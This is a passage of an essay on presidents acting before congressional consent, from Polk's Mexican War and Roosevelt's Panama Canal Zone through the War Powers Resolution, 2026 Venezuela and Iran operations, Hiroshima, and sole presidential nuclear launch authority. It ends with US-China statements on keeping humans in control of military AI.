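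The news reached Washington on the evening of 9 May. Earlier that day Polk and his cabinet had agreed to ask for a declaration of war, on the weaker grounds of unpaid debts and Mexico's refusal to receive an American envoy. He could now tell Congress that Mexico had "shed American blood upon the American soil".

Polk's supporters in the House took a bill that supplied men and money for the war, added a statement that Mexico had started it, and allowed two hours of debate. A member who thought Polk had provoked the fighting could not reject that statement without also voting against help for soldiers under attack. The House passed the bill 174 to 14, and the Senate passed it 40 to 2.

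The opposition Whigs then won control of the House. On 3 January 1848 it voted, by 85 to 81, that President Polk had begun the war "unnecessarily and unconstitutionally". By then American troops had held Mexico City for more than three months. A month after the vote, Mexico signed a treaty giving up about half a million square miles, including California, and in March the Senate approved it by 38 to 14. Senators who thought the war unjust had to consider that rejecting the treaty would probably prolong the fighting.

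Nobody punished Polk. He had promised to serve only one term, so he had no election to fear, and he died three months after leaving office. The Whigs won the next presidential election with General Taylor as their candidate.

In Polk's defence, expansion was popular and he had campaigned on it, so Congress might well have approved the march to the Rio Grande if he had asked. But it never got to vote, and by the time a majority of the House objected, the United States was about to acquire California. Lincoln saw the danger in the precedent, and wrote to a friend that February that if you let a president invade a neighbour whenever he thinks it necessary to repel an invasion, "you allow him to make war at pleasure".

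### The Panama Canal Zone

In 1903 Panama was a province of Colombia, and Theodore Roosevelt wanted to build a canal across it. In August the Colombian senate rejected a treaty that would have leased the land to the United States. Separatists in Panama declared independence on 3 November, the day after an American gunboat arrived. American forces kept Colombia from suppressing the revolt, and Roosevelt recognised the new government within three days.

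On 18 November 1903 Theodore Roosevelt's secretary of state signed a canal treaty with Philippe Bunau-Varilla, a French engineer whom the separatists had appointed as their envoy. It gave the United States permanent control of a strip ten miles wide. A delegation from Panama arrived in Washington just too late to negotiate. Panama's new government disliked the terms but ratified them, since it depended on American warships for protection against Colombia.

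American senators were in a similar position. Some of them thought Roosevelt had committed an act of war against a friendly country, but rejecting the treaty would have put the canal and the new republic at risk. The Senate approved it in February 1904 by 66 votes to 14. Roosevelt later told an audience in California that the usual methods would have produced a long state paper and an endless debate. "I took the Canal Zone and let Congress debate," he said, and work on the canal continued during the debate.

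Later governments corrected part of this. In 1921, two years after Roosevelt's death, the Senate approved a treaty that paid Colombia 25 million dollars. Under treaties signed in 1977, Panama received full control of the canal at the end of 1999, 96 years after the United States was promised control "for ever". Colombia never recovered its province, and after a few decades of Panamanian independence it would have been hard to argue for returning it.

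### Why 34 senators can keep a war going

Congress tried to recover its position in 1973 by passing the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. He must end their involvement within 60 days of that report unless Congress authorises it, with up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely. Under section 5(c), Congress can also order the forces out earlier by a concurrent resolution. This needs a simple majority in each chamber and the president cannot veto it, which would have made stopping a war about as easy as refusing to start one.

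Ten years later, in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about deportation, the Supreme Court held that Congress can create new legal obligations only by passing a measure in both chambers and sending it to the president to sign or veto. No court has ruled on section 5(c), but Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, reports a general view that it fails the same test. Later in 1983 Congress created a fast Senate procedure for joint resolutions, which have the force of law but which the president can veto. Opponents of a war must therefore choose between a resolution that the president cannot veto but will probably ignore, and one that would bind him but that he will probably veto.

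With every member voting, the numbers are as follows:

| | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to authorise a war beforehand | 218 | 51, or 50 and the vice-president |
| Votes needed to stop it over a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Votes that are enough to keep it going | 146 | 34 |

Authorising a war takes a majority in both chambers, but a blocking minority in either one can keep it going. If only 40 senators support a war, a president who asks Congress first will lose the vote, but if he starts the war first, those 40 can stop Congress from ending it for as long as they stay in office. Former government lawyers make this complaint in Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026), and they support bills that would require prior approval again.

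Congress's control of money is a stronger check, because a president who needs new funds needs a majority to vote for them. Congress used this power in 1973 to force Nixon to stop bombing Cambodia. But refusing funds works best against long, expensive wars. It does little against an operation that is over in a day and uses forces Congress has already paid for, and it would not help against a nuclear launch.

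The president's defenders can point out that a president should be free to order many short operations, such as evacuating an embassy under attack. Just Security draws on a review of the reports that presidents have filed under the 1973 law. Nearly 40 concerned hostilities, or a risk of them, in which the stated purpose was to respond to a threat or to protect or rescue people. Thirty of these operations ended within a day or two, before the president had reported them. A prior vote would have been impractical for most of them, and a later vote could not have stopped them because they were already over.

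### Venezuela and Iran

Donald Trump's second administration used force several times without a prior vote in Congress. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. A ceasefire between Israel and Iran followed within days, and the Senate then voted 53 to 47 to reject a resolution against further strikes. From September the armed forces attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the government said were carrying drugs. Resolutions against those attacks and against hostilities with Venezuela also failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026).

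On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid with more than 150 aircraft (Hulme, Irajpanah and Kenealy, *Measuring Congressional Sentiment Toward the Maduro Strike*, 2026). Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* estimates that the raid killed about 75 or 80 people. By long custom, the government tells eight senior members of Congress about such operations in advance, but Jacobson (2026) found that it did not do so this time. The official notification, catalogued as *Report 20260105A* (2026), is dated 5 January, when Maduro was already in New York awaiting trial.

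Three days later the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further military action in Venezuela, with five Republicans in favour. Trump said the five should never hold office again, and his officials called them repeatedly. On 14 January two of them switched sides, and the Senate dismissed the resolution 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie. According to KSL's *Senate narrowly blocks effort to rein in Trump's Venezuela war powers*, the argument for dismissal was that American forces were no longer operating in Venezuela. The raid's quick end had become a reason not to vote on further military action.

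One of the two, Todd Young, said that officials had promised to ask Congress before any further major operation, according to Michigan Public's *Senate Republicans block Venezuela war powers resolution* (2026). The written promise, quoted by the House Republican Policy Committee, contains the words "circumstances permitting". So the vote gave Congress a little influence over what came next, but none over the raid.

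The administration said the raid was a law-enforcement operation and not a war. It could also argue that Maduro would have escaped if he had known of the plan. That is a good reason not to hold a public debate beforehand, but a weaker reason not to tell any of the eight members of Congress whom presidents normally trust with such plans.

The Iran war is the better test of what Congress can do once a war has begun, because it was public, unpopular and long. American and Israeli forces attacked on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the sixty-day deadline was 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, although the navy was blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian ship on 19 April. Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, argued that the sixty-day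 clock had never stopped, in a discussion summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*.

Nine resolutions against the war failed before the House passed one on 3 June, by 215 votes to 208. The Senate agreed on 23 June, by 50 to 48. Both chambers had now ordered a president to withdraw forces under the 1973 law for the first time, and it had taken them 115 days. As a concurrent resolution, the measure was not subject to a veto; overriding one would have required 282 and 66 votes at the same attendance. Zengerle reports that the White House nevertheless said the resolution had no legal force and that the hostilities were over anyway. By mid-July Trump had declared the ceasefire finished and resumed bombing. Just Security reports that the administration seemed to be treating this as a new war with a new sixty-day limit.

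The Senate rejected another resolution 49 to 50 on 24 September, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reported the same day that the campaign group NIAC Action had asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional. In November, Democrats won clear majorities in both chambers. Even so, in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, Anderson (2026) expected them to fall far short of the votes to override a veto. He thought they would have to wait for a bill that Trump needed badly enough to accept limits on the war in return.

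This process may still work. Opponents of American involvement in the war in Yemen could not override Trump's veto in his first term, but Anderson notes that they later got some limits into a defence bill that he had to sign. He also argues that the June resolution could weaken the president's position in court, because presidents have long cited Congress's silence as a sign that it accepts their power to use force. But these remedies take months or years, and none can undo what happened on 28 February. The war was still going on after nearly nine months, two votes in Congress and an election.

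### Can the public freely approve what is already done?

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed a way to reconcile emergency action with democratic control. He worried that courts and legislatures stretch the law to cover whatever officials do in a crisis, and that the stretched law stays in force in ordinary times. He preferred that officials break the law openly. In his model, an official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must then publicly admit what they did and why. The public decides afterwards, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act. It can do so by, for example, passing a law that protects the official from lawsuits, or it can reject the act and leave the official to face trial or impeachment.

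The official cannot know in advance which it will be. Gross wants that uncertainty, because it should discourage officials from breaking the law unless the need seems great enough to risk their careers and freedom.

Lincoln's conduct at the start of the Civil War is the standard favourable example of acting first. Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, when Congress was not in session. Lincoln called out the militia, blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and navy and allowed his generals to hold prisoners without taking them before a judge. Several of these steps probably needed the consent of Congress. When Congress met on 4 July, he told it that he had taken measures, "whether strictly legal or not", because he believed it would ratify them.

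On 6 August 1861 Congress approved Lincoln's orders about the army, the navy and the militia as if it had authorised them in advance. It left out the detentions, which it did not authorise until 1863. This suggests that its members did not simply approve everything he had done. The Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four in 1863, and voters in the loyal states re-elected him the following year.

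This approval was meaningful for several reasons. Lincoln was responding to an attack that had already happened, and he acted mostly by public proclamation. Congress could still have reversed most of what he had done, since a government can lift a blockade and send volunteers home. But Congress's choice was not entirely free. Lincoln had waited eleven weeks before meeting Congress, and by then a Confederate army stood within about thirty miles of Washington. The Union army then lost its first major battle, at Bull Run on 21 July, and refusing to ratify about two weeks later would have thrown the army's legal basis into doubt. Congress also attached the approval to a bill that raised soldiers' pay.

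The earlier numbers help distinguish a free ratification from a forced one. If the public values never having acted at 100 and undoing the act at 95, it can say no and lose little, so a yes is evidence that it approves. If it values undoing the act at only 40, a yes may mean only that it does not want to make things worse.

Gross reasonably replies that the public can treat the act and the official separately. Americans could have kept the Canal Zone and still impeached Roosevelt for the way he got it. An official who expected to be punished would be cautious even about an act nobody could undo. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because people who benefit from the result have a reason to call the official a hero, and legislators who have just voted to keep the territory will find it awkward to prosecute the person who acquired it.

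The public also judges the decision after learning how it turned out. Suppose a president orders a strike with a 30 per cent chance of starting a major war, and no war follows. Voters will probably consider the strike a success, although they might not have accepted the risk if he had asked them first. If ratification depends mostly on luck, it will do little to discourage the next official from taking the same risk.

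Gross's condition that officials must own up also leaves out the hardest cases. A president who hides an act, or who denies that it broke any law, never asks the public to ratify it. If the facts come out thirty years later, many of the people who have to judge him will have grown up with the results.

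## First use of a weapon: the atomic bomb and the rule for launching nuclear weapons

On 6 August 1945, sixteen hours after an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, President Harry Truman announced the attack, and Americans learned that their country had such a weapon. Few secret acts come to light so quickly, and Congress, the courts and the press were free to respond. The case therefore offers a favourable test of how much accountability can achieve after an irreversible act.

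### Who could have objected before Hiroshima

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the size of its plant, payroll and workforce to that of the American car industry. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, because the army told each of them only what the job required. Many of the young women who ran the uranium separators at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what their dials had measured from the news about Hiroshima. The project's size therefore did little to restrain it, since most workers could not refuse to help build a bomb they did not know about.

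Congress paid about two billion dollars for the project, mostly without knowing it. The project's managers hid the money under headings such as "Expediting Production". In 1943 Truman, then a senator who led an inquiry into defence spending, asked the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, what the project was for. Stimson replied that it was secret, and Truman dropped the question. The Atomic Heritage Foundation takes this as a sign of how much Congress trusted Stimson.

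In 1944 Stimson and his colleagues told seven leaders of the House and Senate about the bomb project, and the leaders agreed to get the funding approved without explaining it to the other members. Five members of the House appropriations committee visited Oak Ridge in May 1945, after one of them had threatened to question the spending in public. These few legislators could have objected, but they were deciding only whether to keep funding the project. Nobody asked them whether the United States should use the weapon, or against which targets.

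The prospect of a later inquiry may even have made officials keener to use the bomb. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war economy for President Roosevelt, warned him that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Byrnes was worried that the project would be exposed as a waste of money. An official who expects Congress to ask what it got for two billion dollars has a reason to want a visible result before the war ends. The warning does not show that this motive led to the bombing, but it does show that fear of exposure can give officials a reason to use a secret weapon.

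Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Truman, by then vice-president, heard of the bomb after taking the oath and received a full briefing from Stimson and the project's director, General Leslie Groves, on 25 April. Stimson then set up the Interim Committee, a group of eight officials and scientific administrators, to advise on the weapon. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Over lunch the day before, its members had discussed a harmless demonstration but rejected it because the bomb might fail and the Japanese might move prisoners of war to the site. One member, the navy's under-secretary Ralph Bard, changed his mind and wrote on 27 June that Japan should have a few days' warning, but the plan stayed the same.

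The most organised objections came from scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory. On 11 June seven of them, led by James Franck, urged the government to first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They doubted that Americans would approve of a surprise attack if they knew what the weapon did. Five days later, four senior scientists who advised the Interim Committee answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

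In July the laboratory's director polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46 per cent chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, 26 per cent a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 13 per cent no military use in this war. The result is hard to interpret, because some of the 46 per cent may have thought Hiroshima was a military demonstration. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the effort, collected about seventy signatures on a petition to Truman, but it went through army channels and never reached him.

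These scientists knew enough to object, and did, but they could write only to the officials they were trying to persuade. Telling a newspaper, or a member of Congress who didn't already know about the bomb, would have been a crime. Thousands of people knew something about the bomb, but it was still a fairly deep secret in Pozen's terms, because almost everyone who knew of the plan and could have stopped it had spent years trying to make the bomb work.

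### How much Truman decided

In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts the usual account, in which Truman weighed an invasion of Japan against the atomic bomb and chose the bomb. Ross explains in his review, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, that the project Truman inherited was "essentially self-sustaining" and that his main contribution was to let it continue. Nobody seriously debated whether to drop the bomb.

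Truman intervened once, when Stimson wanted to take Kyoto, the old imperial capital, off the list of targets. Wellerstein argues that Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and that Truman came away believing Hiroshima was a military target, not a city full of civilians. Truman probably believed what he said when he told the public that the bomb had hit a military base.

Truman probably did not expect the second bomb so soon. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the estimates he used had put it at around 24 August. But the army's order of 25 July authorised one bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the attack on Nagasaki on 9 August needed no new approval.

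Some of this evidence is thin. Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* mentions that Stimson's notes of his briefings never record him telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement called the target "Nagasaki Naval Base". But people leave things out of their notes, and a president who knew that American bombers had burned much of Tokyo in March could have guessed what a far more powerful bomb would do. Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors and "not women and children". That fits Wellerstein's account, but it would also fit if Truman had preferred not to ask whether civilians would die.

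According to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), Truman learned that the military planned to drop a third bomb on 19 August, and on 10 August he forbade any further atomic attack without his explicit approval. He told his cabinet that he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids". Wellerstein reads this order as Truman's first full recognition of what he had allowed.

If Wellerstein is right, the decision had nearly been made without Truman, the only person in the chain of command who answered to voters. He had the legal power to stop the attacks but did not understand what he would be stopping. Once he did, he stopped the next one within a day. Elections, hearings and courts played no part in this change, which happened because someone who already had the power to refuse was given the facts and time to act on them.

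### What the public could do from 6 August

The announcement came three days before the attack on Nagasaki, so the public knew about the bomb before its second use. But Congress was in recess, no outsider knew that another attack was due, and three days was too little time to organise a national debate. The two bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year.

On 12 August the government released the Smyth Report, an account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It contained a lot of physics and engineering, but very little about who had decided to use the bomb or what alternatives they had considered. The Franck group's objections appeared in print only in May 1946. In February 1947, after John Hersey's reporting from Hiroshima had upset many readers, Stimson defended the decision in *Harper's Magazine*. He described it as a careful choice that had avoided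 perhaps a million American casualties. Officials evidently felt that they owed the public an explanation, which counts in favour of accountability, but they also controlled most of the record the public needed to judge them.

Congress did more to control future decisions about atomic energy. The War Department wanted a law that gave the armed forces a large role, and scientists from the project, now free to speak, lobbied against it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave control to a civilian commission and created a congressional committee with a right to full information. Military commanders could take possession of weapons only if the president directed it. The act also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, so the public still had no access to much of what Congress could now see.

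The act did not settle who could order an attack. Truman kept that power for himself and resisted giving the armed forces custody of the bombs. Ross reports that Truman handed over a small number during the Korean War, as part of an unspoken bargain for military support when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur. Wellerstein thinks Truman's insistence on control helped prevent further use of the bomb while he was president and establish a norm against using it.

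Accountability led to new institutions, and the lesson could still influence later decisions, because the question of using the bomb came up again in Korea and afterward. Nobody lost office over Hiroshima, and voters elected Truman to a full term in 1948. None of this could undo the first use, and the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949.

Most Americans did not want anyone punished. Gallup first asked about the bombings in the days when Japan was surrendering, and later Gallup and Pew Research Center polls asked similar questions:

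| Year | Pollster | Approved, or thought it justified | Disapproved, or thought it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Gallup | 85% | 10% |
| 1990 | Gallup | 53% | 41% |
| 2005 | Gallup | 57% | 38% |
| 2015 | Pew | 56% | 34% |
| 2025 | Pew | 35% | 31% |

In the 2025 poll, a third of respondents said they were not sure. Pew had switched from telephone interviews to an online survey, which may explain part of the drop since 2015. In a *Fortune* poll published in late 1945, only 4.5 per cent thought that the United States should not have used the bomb at all. About 14 per cent would have dropped one on an unpopulated area first, and 23 per cent regretted that the country had not used many more bombs before Japan could surrender.

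These numbers are the best evidence in defense of the secrecy. The public would quite possibly have approved of using the bomb if asked in July 1945, since the firebombing of Japanese cities was public knowledge and had caused little protest. But the people who answered in 1945 already knew that the war was ending and their relatives were coming home, and they had heard almost nothing about radiation or the alternatives the scientists had proposed. Even if a public debate had not changed the decision to use the bomb, it might have affected the warning, the choice of target, or the three-day interval between Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

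### Whether necessity made the secrecy legitimate

Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the project in *Necessary Secrets* (2010) by arguing that self-preservation is "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". By this reasoning, if the United States had to build the bomb in secret to survive, the secrecy was legitimate because the survival of its democracy outweighed the loss of openness.

There is a strong argument for keeping the decision to build the bomb secret. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, Roosevelt approved uranium research in 1939 because he could not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission the year before. Nobody in Washington could know that the German effort would come to little, and Germany would have learned from an open debate that the Americans thought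 a bomb feasible.

The case for secrecy is weaker for the decision to use the bomb. Gosling notes that American investigators in Europe ended the fear of a German bomb in 1944, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. Japan was not close to having a bomb and could no longer threaten the survival of the United States. The case for using the bomb was that it would shorten the war and save lives, which is a serious justification but a different one from national survival. The secrecy also failed against an important rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies had told Stalin about the project well before anyone told Truman.

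Mokrosinska rejects the step from "necessary" to "legitimate" in Schoenfeld's defence. She argues that officials have democratic authority for an act when they can point to a rule that already allowed it. Nobody can write such a rule for necessity. Any list of emergencies will leave out a future one, and officials who may set aside ordinary law in an emergency will claim that they may set aside the list too, so each new threat becomes a reason to lower the standard a little further.

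She does allow for what she calls vindication, an idea she takes from the philosopher David Owen. An act is vindicated if the community, looking back and taking everything into account, does not regret it, even though it broke principles the community still holds. Unlike authority, which has to exist before the act, vindication can only come later. On this view, the Manhattan Project may turn out to have been worth its secrecy even though it was never a democratic decision.

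This seems a fair description of how many Americans have felt about Hiroshima, but it makes vindication unstable, because the people judging the act change. A large majority did not regret the bombing in 1945, but only about a third called it justified in 2025. The community Mokrosinska has in mind also leaves out the inhabitants of Hiroshima, who would presumably have regretted the bombing throughout.

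Her argument may be too strong if it means that no legislature can ever authorise secret emergency measures. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson hold that citizens can approve secrecy in general terms, once officials admit that they are keeping secrets and explain why. Mokrosinska doubts that public debate can turn necessity into a source of authority, though she thinks some secrecy can be legitimate on other grounds. Building the bomb came closer to meeting Gutmann and Thompson's standard than using it did. Congress had declared war, everyone expected secret weapons research, and a few elected leaders knew where the money went. The government had no comparable approval when it first used the bomb.

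### Who can order a nuclear launch now

Under the United States' rule for any future use of nuclear weapons, the president alone decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the rule's first written form to NSC-30, a 1948 National Security Council paper under which the president would decide on atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required".

How the rule could be changed depends on the legal basis for the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists describes that power as resting largely on policy tradition, which a later law or president could replace. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, treats it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. If that is right, a court might strike down a law limiting it.

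A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase that holds the attack options and communications equipment. The president may consult advisers but does not have to. To give the order, the president contacts the Pentagon's command centre, proves his or her identity with codes from a card, and chooses an option. The centre then sends a coded message to the crews. Land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president's order, and submarines could fire roughly ten minutes later, after which nobody can call the missiles back.

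The president has the least time to decide when responding to an attack. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that. After the warning system detects the launch and officers check it, the president may have about six minutes or less to decide.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the command system consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of this machinery exists to prevent anyone from launching without a valid order. For example, at least two officers must act together to fire a missile. These precautions protect against a rogue officer, but they do not give anyone a vote on whether the president's order is wise.

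General John Hyten told the Senate that, as head of the nuclear forces, his role would be to advise the president, who had the authority to order a launch. The law does provide one check, because officers must refuse an illegal order. *Congress questions the president's sole nuclear authority* (Schifrin) covers a Senate hearing in November 2017 at which Robert Kehler, a retired commander of the nuclear forces, said he would have declined to proceed with an order he thought illegal. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know. The president could presumably replace an officer who refused, and few officers would have time to research whether an order was legal.

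The rule has sometimes been more complicated than the public thought. Dwight Eisenhower worried that a surprise attack might kill him or cut him off from his forces. In 1957 he approved advance instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority if an attack was under way and they could not reach the president in time. Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of these instructions. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the government around 1960, later wrote that some commanders had passed the authority to subordinates.

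Eisenhower's reasons for delegating were sound but incomplete. If killing the president could disable the American arsenal, an enemy would have a strong motive to try. Delegation removed that motive, but it also meant that unelected officers could start a nuclear war because of a broken radio link and a mistaken report. Documents confirming the arrangement became public only in 1998. Until then, voters who thought that the president alone controlled the weapons were mistaken.

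### Scarry and Dahl on government without consent

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that no procedure can repair this. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* sets out her reasoning. She calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let very few people kill a very large number. The American constitution put two obstacles in the way of war: Congress had to declare it, and then large numbers of citizens had to be willing to fight it. Soldiers can refuse, and she points out that some 250,000 deserted the Confederate army in the Civil War.

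A nuclear attack requires neither a declaration of war nor an army. Scarry argues that this follows from the weapon's design and would be true under any president. In *An Interview with Elaine Scarry* (Ablow, 2019), she says that people have adapted to it over seven decades by falling silent about their own defence. She also compares a nuclear attack to a procedure with 10,000 steps, in which people who call nuclear war merely a future danger are thinking only of the last step. The country has already completed the other 9,999, from splitting the atom to assigning missiles to cities, and the last takes minutes.

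Secrecy makes this worse. Scarry counts nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to it. In eight of them, the public found out only thirty or forty years later. She wants nuclear weapons abolished and proposes, as a first step, that presidents report each year how often they considered a nuclear option.

Scarry is surely right about the second obstacle, the need for soldiers' cooperation. A president who needs a hundred thousand soldiers needs them to cooperate for months, while a missile crew has a few minutes and has trained not to hesitate. She is less convincing about the first, the need for Congress's consent. Harvard Magazine reports that she called Congress "majestic" in the five wars it declared, including the war with Mexico in 1846. But that war was already under way when Polk brought it to Congress, which shows that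 presidents could leave Congress little choice long before they had nuclear weapons.

*Bomb Control*, a 2015 review of Scarry's book in Issues in Science and Technology, raises a more practical objection. Much of the pressure on the president comes from keeping land-based missiles ready to launch before an enemy can destroy them. If the United States took them off alert, the president would have hours or days to consult others, and submarines could still retaliate. The review also notes that the world's arsenals had shrunk from more than 60,000 warheads in the late 1980s to about 10,000. Some of what Scarry attributes to the weapon itself therefore results from policies that governments can change.

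The political scientist Robert Dahl had raised a related worry in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He used the word *guardianship* for rule by a minority that claims to be specially qualified, an idea that goes back to Plato. He thought Americans had come closest to accepting it in nuclear policy. A people can delegate a task and keep final control over it, but Dahl feared that Americans had also given up final control over nuclear policy.

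The case for guardians is that the subject is technical and most citizens know little about it. Dahl replied that a good decision also needs moral judgement about how many deaths an aim can justify and what risks to impose on people not yet born, and physicists and generals have no special training in that. Even the technical questions depend on guesses about how an enemy will behave, and no expert has experience of a nuclear war between two states that both have nuclear weapons. But Dahl did not think ordinary elections were enough, since voters choose between candidates on dozens of issues. He suggested giving randomly chosen groups of citizens the time and information to study such questions and advise on them.

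The problem is easier to fix in Dahl's account than in Scarry's, because he attributes it to the relation between citizens and experts, which a country can improve without disarming. In Scarry's account, the problem comes from the weapon itself and lasts as long as the weapon does.

### Changing the rule before anyone uses it

The best reply to both of them is that the rule is public. Every adult American can find out before choosing a president that the president may order a nuclear strike alone. Voters who dislike the rule have had eighty years to elect people who will change it, and the rule does no harm while the weapons remain unused. If a president did order a strike, today's citizens, unlike the people of 1945, would face a decision made under a rule they had left in place.

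Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have tried to change the launch rule. They first introduced a bill to restrict first use in 2016, when Barack Obama was president. They introduced it again in January 2017 (Council for Livable World, *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use of Nuclear*, 2017) and announced another version in 2023, under a president of their own party (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2023). So it would be unfair to treat the idea as merely a reaction to Donald Trump.

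The current bill, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would forbid spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. A strike counts as first use if it is launched before the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has taken place against the United States or its allies.

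This leaves retaliation to the president, which answers the usual objection that Congress cannot meet in six minutes. A country that strikes first generally chooses the moment, so it has more time than one under attack. But the wording does not settle whether a strike has taken place when radar shows missiles in the air and none has landed, and a president who waited for certainty might lose the land-based missiles. A president with good evidence that an enemy was about to launch would also have to ask Congress, and the request might set off the attack.

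Markey's bill had six co-sponsors in 2025, none of them Republican. It has been in committee since its introduction (BillTrack50, 2025), and wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on Lieu's House version since its referral to committee. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. Senate, 2025). No version has passed either chamber, and both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. The Democratic majorities elected in November may give the next version a vote, but the president could still veto it.

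One reading of this record is that Americans have considered the rule and kept it. One reason to keep it is the American promise to defend Japan, South Korea and the European members of NATO, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Some of these governments fear that a rival would doubt the promise if Congress had to vote first. Obama considered renouncing first use in 2016, and Joe Biden had spoken in favour of a narrower nuclear policy before he became president. Neither made the change, partly because allies objected.

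The other reading is that most people have never considered the rule. Harvard Magazine cites a 2004 poll in which a majority of Americans guessed that the country had about 200 nuclear weapons, when it had thousands. It adds that most do not know their government has a first-use policy. In 2019, after University of Maryland researchers explained the issue and the arguments on both sides, about two-thirds of respondents wanted to require Congress to declare war before a first strike. Few of them are likely to choose a senator on that basis, and a rule can last for decades when most people oppose it only mildly.

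The rule is also harder to remove than it was to make. Truman's government adopted it in a policy paper without a vote in Congress. To replace it, opponents need either a president willing to give up some of the office's greatest power or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

Requiring Congress's prior consent might not prevent a first strike. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran that the United States could end either by an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or by a nuclear attack on a city that would kill 100,000 civilians. About 60 per cent approved of the nuclear attack. A vote in Congress would still make such an attack a democratic decision, which has some value for those who must live with it afterwards.

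The reply partly supports the defender's position. Voters have a chance to correct this rule before it does irreversible harm, which nobody outside the project had in 1945. But they can correct only the parts of the rule they know about. Under Eisenhower, a citizen could have campaigned successfully to keep the launch decision with the president and never learned that some generals already had a share in it.

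### One human or several

Governments have recently argued about the narrower question of whether a human has to make the decision at all. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in control of decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. At a military AI conference in Seoul in September 2024, officials adopted a non-binding document that described human control over nuclear weapons as essential. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign. Two months later Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm the American commitment when he met Xi in Beijing.

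Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two governments described the talks differently. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a television interview the next day, as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own remark rather than a joint agreement, and does not mention military operations or nuclear weapons.

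The accounts are compatible, since a leader who wants all AI under human control presumably wants this for military AI too. But Bessent's version would be a commitment that somebody could break, while Xinhua's is closer to a shared hope. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two governments have somewhere to discuss it, since they had agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

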